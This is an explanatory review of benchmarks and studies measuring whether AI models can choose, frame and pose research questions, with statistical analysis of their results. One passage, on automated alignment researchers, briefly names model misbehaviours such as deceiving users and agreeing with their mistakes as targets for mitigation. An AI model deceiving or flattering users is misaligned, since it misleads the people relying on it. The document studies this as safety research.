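All four tests need someone to judge which questions are good. The simplest method is to compare a model's choice with what researchers did, but *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) shows that this can penalise a reasonable answer. In one of its cases, training had made a system's research ideas simpler without improving the best of them. The researchers chose to improve the agent that carried out the ideas, while Claude Opus 4.5 proposed fixing the training objective. The model's answer was marked wrong, although it addressed the failure directly.

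Having experts judge proposals without seeing the researchers' choice avoids this problem, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that judging an idea before anyone carries it out is subjective even for experts. It also notes that an idea may look less novel after someone has carried it out. Experts also tend to prefer familiar ideas, so a test based on their agreement may understate progress on new frameworks. Such a test may also overstate the progress of a model that has only learned what experts like.

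Researchers could test models on old questions, because history has shown which ones were fruitful, but the models' training data includes that history. Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date reduce this problem, but they are much less capable than frontier models. The outcomes of new questions can't be in the training data, but nobody knows yet which questions will prove fruitful.

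This dilemma is much less severe for tests of execution. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They ran every AI system themselves, with no human help after the start, and had at least two specialists referee each anonymous solution. These controls would also suit a framing test, but an unpublished question is only one mathematician's choice, while a proof can be right or wrong regardless of how the mathematician solved the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures, or useful definitions and frameworks, so they test only proofs.

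### Would anyone recognise a machine-made framework?

*Quo Vadis?* raises the possibility that a framework produced by an advanced AI system could look implausible, unintelligible or hallucinatory to scientists who think within the current paradigm. Its precedent is Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists largely ignored from their publication in 1866 until 1900. It also mentions the hypothesis of an "alien space of science", made up of research directions that scientists overlook because they lack the concepts or intuitions to see them.

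This could make the gap appear constant when it is shrinking. If a share $f$ of a model's proposals are valuable new frameworks and experts recognise a share $r$ of those, they accept a share $fr$ of all its proposals. Suppose one model has $f = 2\%$ and $r = 50\%$, and its successor has $f = 4\%$ but produces stranger frameworks, so $r$ falls to 25%. Experts accept 1% of the proposals in both cases and conclude that nothing has improved.

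But most unintelligible proposals are probably bad, and someone who wanted to believe in a model could excuse any amount of nonsense this way. The recognition problem is a reason to look for a different test, but it isn't evidence that hidden successes exist.

Researchers could also test a framework by giving it to a group of people or AI systems that did not invent it, while a control group gets the same data and time but not the framework. If the group with the framework solves problems or makes correct predictions that the control group cannot, the framework has some value, even if experts dislike it. Mendel's laws would have passed, since they predict the ratios of traits in new crosses. This test still favours frameworks that help with problems people already recognise. A framework whose main merit is to pose new problems would need longer to show its value, as the idea of the quantum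 did after 1900.

### How many questions would a test need?

Suppose one model chooses the better of two research questions 60% of the time and another 70%. To detect this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4 + 0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

independent questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% probability, and the bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance.

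Small tests are much less informative than they look. For a model that guesses between two options, the 95% margin of error on 92 questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

so a score anywhere from 40% to 60% is compatible with guessing. With ten questions, the margin is 31 points.

Testing the main prediction takes even more data, because it compares two changes. If execution rises from 60% to 70% while framing stays at 60%, four scores are uncertain instead of two, and detecting the difference takes about 730 questions per model on each test. Fewer would be enough if every model answered the same questions, since a question's difficulty would then affect all of them.

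The questions must also be independent. If researchers take five questions from each paper and the answers within a paper have a correlation of 0.3, they need to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (5-1)\times 0.3 = 2.2$$

That increases the number of questions from 353 to nearly 780, drawn from about 155 papers. This is feasible for choices between existing proposals but not for paradigm invention, because there haven't been hundreds of comparable scientific revolutions. Evidence about revolutions will have to come from a small number of cases, too few to give a reliable curve.

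### How each view can avoid refutation

A defender of the structural view can respond to any success by saying that people had already framed the problem, and this is nearly always partly true. If a machine had proposed light quanta in 1905, a sceptic could have said that Wien had supplied the formula, Boltzmann the link between entropy and probability, and Planck the constant. By that standard, Einstein did not frame the problem either. A fair rule would apply equally to a machine and a person who made the same contribution. Tian and Narayanan's rule does, because it depends on where the decisive formulation came from.

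A defender of the narrowing view can respond to any failure by saying that the next model will succeed. This is sometimes reasonable, since models have acquired many abilities that their predecessors lacked. But if no number of failures would count against the view, it makes no prediction about any existing model.

RAND's commentary predicts that the argument will continue for years, because "novel" and "useful" are vague, experts will disagree about particular results, and it is hard to judge afterwards how much credit a model deserves. This describes arguments about individual discoveries well, but defenders of the two views could do better by committing to specific tests before the next models appear. Defenders of the structural view could list open questions they consider unframed and say what a machine would have to contribute to change their minds. Defenders of the narrowing view could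 say how much the framing score should rise with a tenfold increase in compute, and how many such increases without a rise would lead them to abandon their view.

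## Are models getting better at choosing research directions?

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to measure research taste directly, with conflicting results. In one test, the best model designs experiments more efficiently than human experts. In another, models released only months earlier can hardly tell which of two research proposals an expert would prefer. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in what the model must choose and who decides which choice was right.

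### Next steps in real research sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the step from Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time.

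The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point gain runs from about 1 to 25 points. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so an interval that accounts for this may be narrower.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, and it warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Mythos Preview's score of 64% therefore doesn't mean that it has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

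How a model compares with researchers overall depends on how common the two kinds of moment are. If a share $w$ of all moments are weak ones and the rest are strong, Mythos Preview wins

$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w)$$

of the time. For it to win half of all moments, the weak share must be

$$w = \frac{0.50-0.20}{0.64-0.20} \approx 0.68$$

So Mythos Preview would match the researchers only if they made weak choices about 68% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the figure is 97%. If the researchers made weak and strong choices equally often, Mythos Preview would win 42% of the time.

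Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind is. It also gives the 20% as a single figure for all the models, so Mythos Preview may have done better. If it won 30% of the strong moments, the break-even share would fall to 59%.

These scores also need careful reading because a model exactly as good as the researchers would not score 50% on either set. Suppose the model's choices and the researchers' choices vary in quality to the same extent, independently of each other, and that the weak moments are the worse half of the researchers' choices. A typical choice from that half beats only a quarter of all choices, so an equally good model would win 75% of the weak moments and, by the same reasoning, 25% of the strong ones. The actual scores of 64% and 20% suggest that the model is somewhat worse than the researchers. This is only a rough guide, because the expected scores would change if Anthropic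 chose more extreme moments.

The low score on strong moments shows that the judge didn't simply favour Claude's suggestions. But the judge knew what had happened after the researcher's step and could only imagine what would have happened after Claude's. This helps Claude when the researcher's step led to a detour and hurts it when the step worked. Somebody has to carry out Claude's suggestions to remove this problem.

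### Choosing experiments on a budget

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did this for eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each task sets the research problem in advance, and the model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code, so being a better programmer gives a model little advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours of real time.

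Sherburn measures taste by how little computation a researcher needs to reach a given score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert needs}}{\text{compute the model needs}}$$

If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours of computation and a model reaches it after 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, of the 20 models tested, which were released between 2023 and 2026. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The 95% interval for its multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, which is wide, as expected with only eight tasks, but entirely above 1.

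How fast models are improving depends on the measure. The multiplier of frontier models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores have not sped up in the same way and double every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 hours, 65 after 20 and 67 after 40. A model that scores 60 after 40 hours has done what the expert did in a quarter of the time, so its multiplier is 0.25. A model that scores 65 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that scores 67 has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles each time, although the second doubling adds only two points to the score. The faster trend may therefore matter a lot to a laboratory that is short of computation, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models' ideas have changed.

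Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found large differences between models when it had agents try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, in fewer steps. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. They differed from the rest in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. Prime Intellect had cut off internet access because it suspected that agents in earlier experiments had focused too much on other people's existing changes to the code. Even so, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature.

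In both experiments, the model learns from each result before it chooses again. A poor first choice can still be useful if the model identifies why it failed. But researchers often have to choose between projects before they have any results.

### Choosing between proposals

Opus 5 was one of the two best models at speeding up NanoGPT, but it was close to guessing when Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Each question shows a model two proposals and asks which one an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues established the right answers as follows:

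1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.
4. Baig and colleagues looked for pairs of proposals where one researcher had strong confidence in both ratings and the ratings differed by at least two points. They let no proposal appear more than ten times.

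This left 92 pairs. For each pair, the confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues used the ratings of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. These ratings agreed with the right answers 77% of the time.

Experts would do much worse than 77% on an ordinary choice between proposals, since that figure applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Sometimes one had misread a proposal, but more often they disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, so a model with good taste could still lose points if it disagreed with those three.

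Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. These are the scores for nine of them, each at the highest reasoning setting it completed:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
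| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |

There is no obvious upward trend in how well models choose research directions, although execution improved quickly over much of this period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This appears to fit the structural view, which predicts that execution keeps improving while judgment stays flat.

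But TASTE is too small to support that conclusion. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so two models would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. TASTE could therefore easily miss a gain as large as the one in Anthropic's next-step test. The pairs are also not independent, since they draw on only 50 proposals.

Even Fable 5's score of 60% could be luck. A model that guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 55 of 92 pairs right. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one did this well would be

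$$1 - 0.96^{19} \approx 0.54$$

The evidence for a gap between models and experts is stronger, since chance alone would not explain the difference between Opus 5's 51% and the experts' 77%. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because when Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, the experts' figure fell to about 70%, while Fable 5 scored 62%.

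### Why the models chose badly

Between low and maximum reasoning effort, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it rated them one at a time. It was the only model that improved in both formats, which makes the effect more convincing than a gain in one format would be. If the narrowing view is right, stronger models should use extra computation to choose better. Fable 5 fits this prediction, but most of the other frontier models do not.

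Scores also varied with the wording of the task. In the main test, the model had to predict one particular researcher's rating. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Opus 5's gain could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat 51% as a fixed measure of that model's taste. Extra reasoning also generally helped less when models gave their own judgment. Some of Fable 5's improvement may therefore have come from getting better at predicting people's opinions.

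Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better, by as much as 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model's score did not depend on whether the better proposal came first. Even so, models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower. A model that applied a consistent standard for what makes a project worthwhile should be less sensitive to order.

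The models also gave too much weight to the question that prompted a proposal. Fable 5 judged 69% of pairs correctly when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

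There are only 18 of these pairs, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the mistake is relevant to problem framing. Developers train models to do what people ask, but a researcher judging a proposal has to consider whether the question is a good one, and may prefer a project that answers a better question than the one posed.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with their own preferences. So the models could recognise something the researchers valued, but gave it little weight when choosing between proposals. Developers might be able to correct this with training or better instructions, which would be harder if the models couldn't recognise novelty.

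The test is also limited because it includes few excellent proposals. Only 20 of the researchers' 1,071 ratings were the top score, which was for proposals comparable to those of a full-time AI safety researcher. Most pairs therefore test whether a model can tell a mediocre proposal from a poor one. Excellent proposals might be easier to recognise because they stand out, or harder because they are unlike the others.

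### Using outcomes instead of opinions

TastyBench, a small benchmark from 2025, avoids the need for a panel of experts by using citations. Its creators collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to the growth in citations:

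$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the number of citations after time $t$, and the slope $b$ is the paper's "citation velocity". They hoped the velocity would show how much a paper had helped other researchers.

An LLM then reduced each paper to its core idea, leaving out the results, and a judge model chose one idea from each pair. The creators turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system from chess and compared it with the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. Asking them explicitly to predict citation velocity didn't help, and more detailed summaries helped little.

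TastyBench set a very different task from the one on which Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judges succeeded, so the two results may not conflict. Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers with large citation gaps, whereas every paper in TastyBench had done fairly well. With only 38 papers, a real but modest correlation of 0.3 could also go undetected. Nobody gave the same task to human researchers, so the result doesn't show that people would do better. The result is also limited to models from 2025.

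Another approach is to try two ideas and see which one works. Baig and colleagues mention two projects from 2025 that measure taste by experimental results, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* and *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Experimental results have a clear advantage over TASTE's answer key because they can contradict the experts.

But the idea that is more likely to work is not always the better one to pursue. Imagine that a laboratory can test either a small adjustment with a 90% chance of cutting training costs by 1%, or a new design with a 10% chance of cutting them by 50%. The expected savings are

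$$0.9 \times 1\% = 0.9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 50\% = 5\%$$

A model that correctly predicts which idea will work should choose the adjustment, even though the laboratory would usually do better to try the new design. Such a test probably puts new frameworks at a disadvantage, since most attempts to create one fail. A fairer test would also have to measure how much each success was worth, which requires some of the judgment that experimental results were supposed to replace.

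### Correct, but met with a shrug

The experience of Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, shows more clearly what a lack of taste looks like in practice. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped "fighting" Claude and let it find problems that suited its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. NDTV Profit reports that the toolkit computed 30 complex integrals in particle physics, half of which nobody had calculated before.

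Similar calculations appear in many sciences, so Claude then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. According to the post's introductory summary, these connections were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable" at first. Schwartz then worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that researchers in their fields cared about.

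In three months, this produced 36 manuscripts across 18 fields. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* describes the specialist's contribution as reframing the question. Claude could do the technical work. It reproduced results from one of Schwartz's own papers in about 20 minutes, though the original code had taken him weeks to write. Schwartz still doesn't trust it to judge what is interesting, and he advises scientists to make that judgment themselves.

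This is one scientist's account, and it includes no measure of how often a human newcomer to ecology would have produced something equally dull. Schwartz was himself new to ecology. He says he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones, so some of the unremarkable results may reflect his lack of knowledge as well as Claude's lack of taste. But Claude had presumably read far more ecology than he had, and it still didn't anticipate the indifferent response.

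His experience also shows how models' skill at execution can influence which problems scientists choose. A scientist who looks for Claude-shaped problems, meaning those that current models can solve, will get more done. But specialists may not consider those problems important, which is why he needed specialists to redirect the work.

### How far up the five levels?

The evidence of improvement is strongest at the lowest of the five levels, choosing the next step in a project whose question has already been chosen. Anthropic's next-step test, TasteVal and the NanoGPT experiment all concern this level. TasteVal suggests that the best model now chooses next steps better than a small group of experts. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test that skill.

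TASTE, TastyBench and the studies on predicting experimental results concern the next level, choosing between existing proposals. In TASTE, models did clearly worse than experts judging pairs with a clear preference, but the test is too small to show whether newer models are catching up. Running TASTE and TasteVal on the same models would help. If Opus 5.5 were excellent at choosing experiments but still near chance at choosing proposals, that would be good evidence that the two abilities develop separately. These results will need updating soon, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by 10 November 2026, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

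The training-signal argument implies faster progress at the lowest level, because an experiment can show within hours whether a step was useful. This difference is also consistent with the narrowing view, so it doesn't settle the dispute. None of the tests requires a model to pose a new question, redescribe a problem or replace a framework. Schwartz's account includes new questions and a reframed problem, but the specialist did the reframing.

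## Can models pose research questions of their own?

A model with poor taste could still be a good source of research questions if somebody else picks out the good ones. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large test of this. It involved over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 each wrote a research idea, and 79 (including some of the writers) reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them.

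The competing ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The agent read papers, generated thousands of ideas and ranked them. Reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, but slightly less feasible. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since most of the writers came up with them for the study.

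Si and colleagues did part of the framing themselves. They set seven topics, such as reducing factual errors in LLMs, and asked for solutions that rely on prompting. The agent could choose a specific problem within a topic, but it couldn't decide that another topic mattered more.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, either an AI idea or a human one. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which others reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

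An idea can therefore sound better than it turns out to be, which is a problem for any test where judges only read proposals. *MLR-Bench* (2025), one such test, had six later models propose ideas for 201 tasks based on machine-learning workshop topics. An LLM judge rated the ideas highly for consistency and significance, but lower for novelty and feasibility. Even the small Ministral-8B did fairly well on feasibility, so model size may not be the only factor.

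The models in these studies had no chance to try an idea, see it fail and propose a better one. Most researchers arrive at their good ideas this way, and newer agents can also test and revise ideas.

### Ideas with feedback, for a problem people chose

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine Claude agents that recovered 97% of a performance gap in April 2026, compared with 23% for two human researchers. People chose the problem, the two models, the datasets and the scoring method in advance, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents received a score for every attempt.

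Without these directions, the agents improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In development runs, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and performance was much worse. Many of the ideas sounded well-founded but did not work, much as in Si and colleagues' follow-up. Agents that worked out the details as they went could drop a bad idea after a quick experiment.

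The agents' methods made no clear difference to a production model, and they did not always work on new datasets. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new mathematics and code datasets. One worked on both, while the other failed on code.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems. Again people chose them, this time ten ways in which a model can misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. People also picked three to five benchmarks for each. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then invented training methods and tested them on small models. If a method closes a fraction $c_i$ of the gap to a perfect score on benchmark $i$, its overall score on $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean

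$$(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scores zero, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 20%.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each coming up with ideas. They submitted 30, covering seven of the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

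Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the scoring is harsh on first attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The agents' score is the best of about 150. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. The result may reflect better ideas, but it is stronger evidence that agents can search more widely than people.

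### Do agents still need a direction?

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

This seems to conflict with the April study, where assigned directions helped a lot. Perhaps Opus 4.8 needs less guidance than Opus 4.6, the model behind the April agents. That would fit the narrowing view, which predicts that each generation loses less when people stop framing problems for it. But the August agents also began with a shared literature survey, which could have suggested directions to them. In a single pair of runs, removing the survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Finding out which explanation is right would require running both models in the same setup.

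An agent that does not benefit from human ideas may not need them, but it may also be too weak to use them. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), ideas from leading papers and competition entries did not consistently help an agent built on GPT-4o.

In both Anthropic studies, humans still chose the target. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models, which would leave their agents with nothing to optimise. Somebody has to notice such a failure and decide how to measure it, which is problem framing. Without a reliable measure, an agent's mistakes may also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents detect.

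### An open question with no score to climb

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents get a question but no score. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors gave no hints about promising approaches. One question was how to control the "personas" that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when tabular data have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

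An agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days and \$3,000 of model use for each question, plus computation for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data-shift paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did not fail at the engineering, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Nor did they fail at the first ideas. Both authors found the opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The trouble came when those hypotheses ran into difficulty:

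1. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them after weak results.
2. They settled early on what was left. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
3. AI reviewers criticised the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
4. They never started again from scratch, even though both finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

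One of the authors observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

The data-shift agent did change the question, but it replaced it with a bad one. It ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then set out to show that no detector using the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones. That claim was much harder to support, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence about untried methods. A researcher might have looked for better data or asked which kinds of change are detectable. That would have been a redescription of the problem, the fourth of the five levels. The agents' failure to attempt one is the most direct evidence so far of a gap in framing during a project.

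Part of this may be due to the setup. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged papers with negative results. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team discloses that some of its leading members doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the team saw most of the same problems when it repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to develop one. It did find a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones.

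Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail in this way, and stronger models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and they plan to use newer models on a larger set of papers.

### Starting with less than a question

Given a well-posed problem from a published AI paper, LLMs can usually propose a workable solution, though seldom the paper's own. Problems that nobody has solved are harder. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 of these from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 14.0% of them, according to the benchmark's judges. People wrote the problems in both cases, but several newer tests give the system less to start with.

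*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) starts some tasks from a workshop's call for papers, which lists broad themes but does not single out a problem. Others start from a survey article with a numbered list of open problems, and the model must address at least one of them. In both cases the model must state its own question, hypothesis and success criteria, and fit the project into 200 hours of GPU time. Comparing the two would help show how much a good proposal depends on someone else having listed the problems.

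*EurekaBench* (2026) starts from observations instead. In each of its 26 problems, drawn from fields such as neuroscience and astrophysics, an agent has four hours to experiment and work out what mechanism produced the observations. The benchmark has an answer key because human scientists had already found the mechanisms, but those scientists had also decided which observations were worth explaining.

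Systems already in laboratories show a similar division of work. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for objectives that researchers set. A system called Robin can also use the results of one experiment to suggest the next question. When researchers gave it dry macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, it proposed making certain retinal cells better at clearing away debris. It then recommended checking which genes became more active in cells treated with one compound. The researchers found increased activity in a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, which gave them a new lead.

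This is probably F-1 on Tian and Narayanan's scale. People supplied the disease, and Robin turned it into a question about a process in cells. Whether that materially changed the direction of the research depends on how obvious the idea already was to specialists.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built its AI Scientist to do everything from finding an idea to writing the paper. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, one of the system's papers passed a first round of peer review, as did more than two-thirds of human papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that the venue was a workshop and that only one of Sakana's three submissions scored above the threshold. A workshop has a theme, so the system didn't choose its topic freely.

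### From a vague feeling to a proposal

Researchers often sense that something is wrong before they can say what. For a benchmark called TF-Bench, Yu and Qiu used the language model Grok 4.3 to help write 52 short prompts meant to capture this stage. Forty hint at a difficulty in a scientific field, and the other 12 contain only a loose metaphor. In one of the 12, someone can't fit everything into a suitcase until they rearrange it, and wonders whether the arrangement was the problem. The system has to turn this into a research proposal about extreme weather.

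Yu and Qiu's own system, InciteResearch, works in three stages:

1. It asks questions until it can identify a specific source of dissatisfaction.
2. It lists hidden assumptions behind the usual approach and chooses one to break.
3. It checks whether the proposed method really follows from the new framing, and looks for simpler alternatives.

In the second stage, it scores each assumption $a$ for how feasible it would be to do without it, $\phi(a)$, and how novel the result would be, $\nu(a)$. It then picks the assumption with the largest product:

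$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, \phi(a)\,\nu(a)$$

If one assumption scores 0.9 for feasibility and 0.2 for novelty, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.18 and 0.30, so the system breaks the second assumption.

Two LLMs scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The comparison is with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, responding to an ordinary prompt:

| | Ordinary prompt | InciteResearch | InciteResearch without stage 2 |
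|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.67 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| Impact | 3.81 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Feasibility | 3.44 | 3.09 | 2.72 |

Questioning assumptions seems to account for the gain, since the system without this stage did worse than an ordinary prompt. But in the averages, the 12 metaphors together count as much as the 40 scientific prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the gain in novelty falls from 0.58 to about 0.42 points. In the one example with published figures, InciteResearch also produced about ten times as much text as the ordinary prompt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

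A bigger problem is that the judges' instructions define novelty partly as breaking assumptions, which is what the second stage tells the model to do. Two professors scored 26 of the proposals, and the LLM judges agreed with them moderately well (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 between the professors). Nobody carried out the proposals, and Si and colleagues' experience suggests that this omission matters most for ideas that judges consider novel but not very feasible.

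Even so, the metaphors led to more novel proposals than the scientific prompts did (4.33 against 4.17). A remark about luggage contributes almost nothing to climate science, so most of the framing must have come from the model. With an ordinary prompt, though, the metaphors lowered the novelty score. The model could apparently propose a new framing, but did so much more readily when told to look for assumptions to break.

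### Asking agents for a list of problems

A team that includes Duraisamy asked AI systems to suggest problems for the Scientific Challenge Atlas, a public list of open problems launched in September 2026. Duraisamy wants human judgement to be a permanent part of AI research systems. Dnews, a Greek news site, reports that the team gave hundreds of agents as much time and computation as they needed and asked them to find scientific problems that looked important and solvable. The agents could draw on their existing knowledge and read recent papers.

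The team based this on the more than 1,000 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Those problems grew out of decades of conversation among mathematicians, and the team wondered whether agents could imitate that process much faster. They estimated how hard a new problem would be by having AI systems reproduce published results, measuring the computation this took, and extrapolating.

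The University of Michigan's computational science institute (MICDE) hosts the list. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* requires each entry to have a stated question, a description of what an answer would look like and a way to verify it. The evidence needed to answer the question must also already exist. These rules are sensible for a list that AI systems should be able to work through, but they exclude many of the questions that matter for paradigm invention. In 1900, for example, nobody could have described how to verify an answer to the question of what Planck's energy elements were.

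MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* opens with four problems, all from theoretical physics. One is whether the predictions of maximal supergravity, a theory of gravity, stay finite in an especially difficult calculation with more than three million integrals. Physicists have been working towards this calculation for over 16 years, so the question isn't new, whoever proposed it. To judge how well the agents pose questions, we would need their full list of proposals and specialists' opinions on which were new and which were worth solving.

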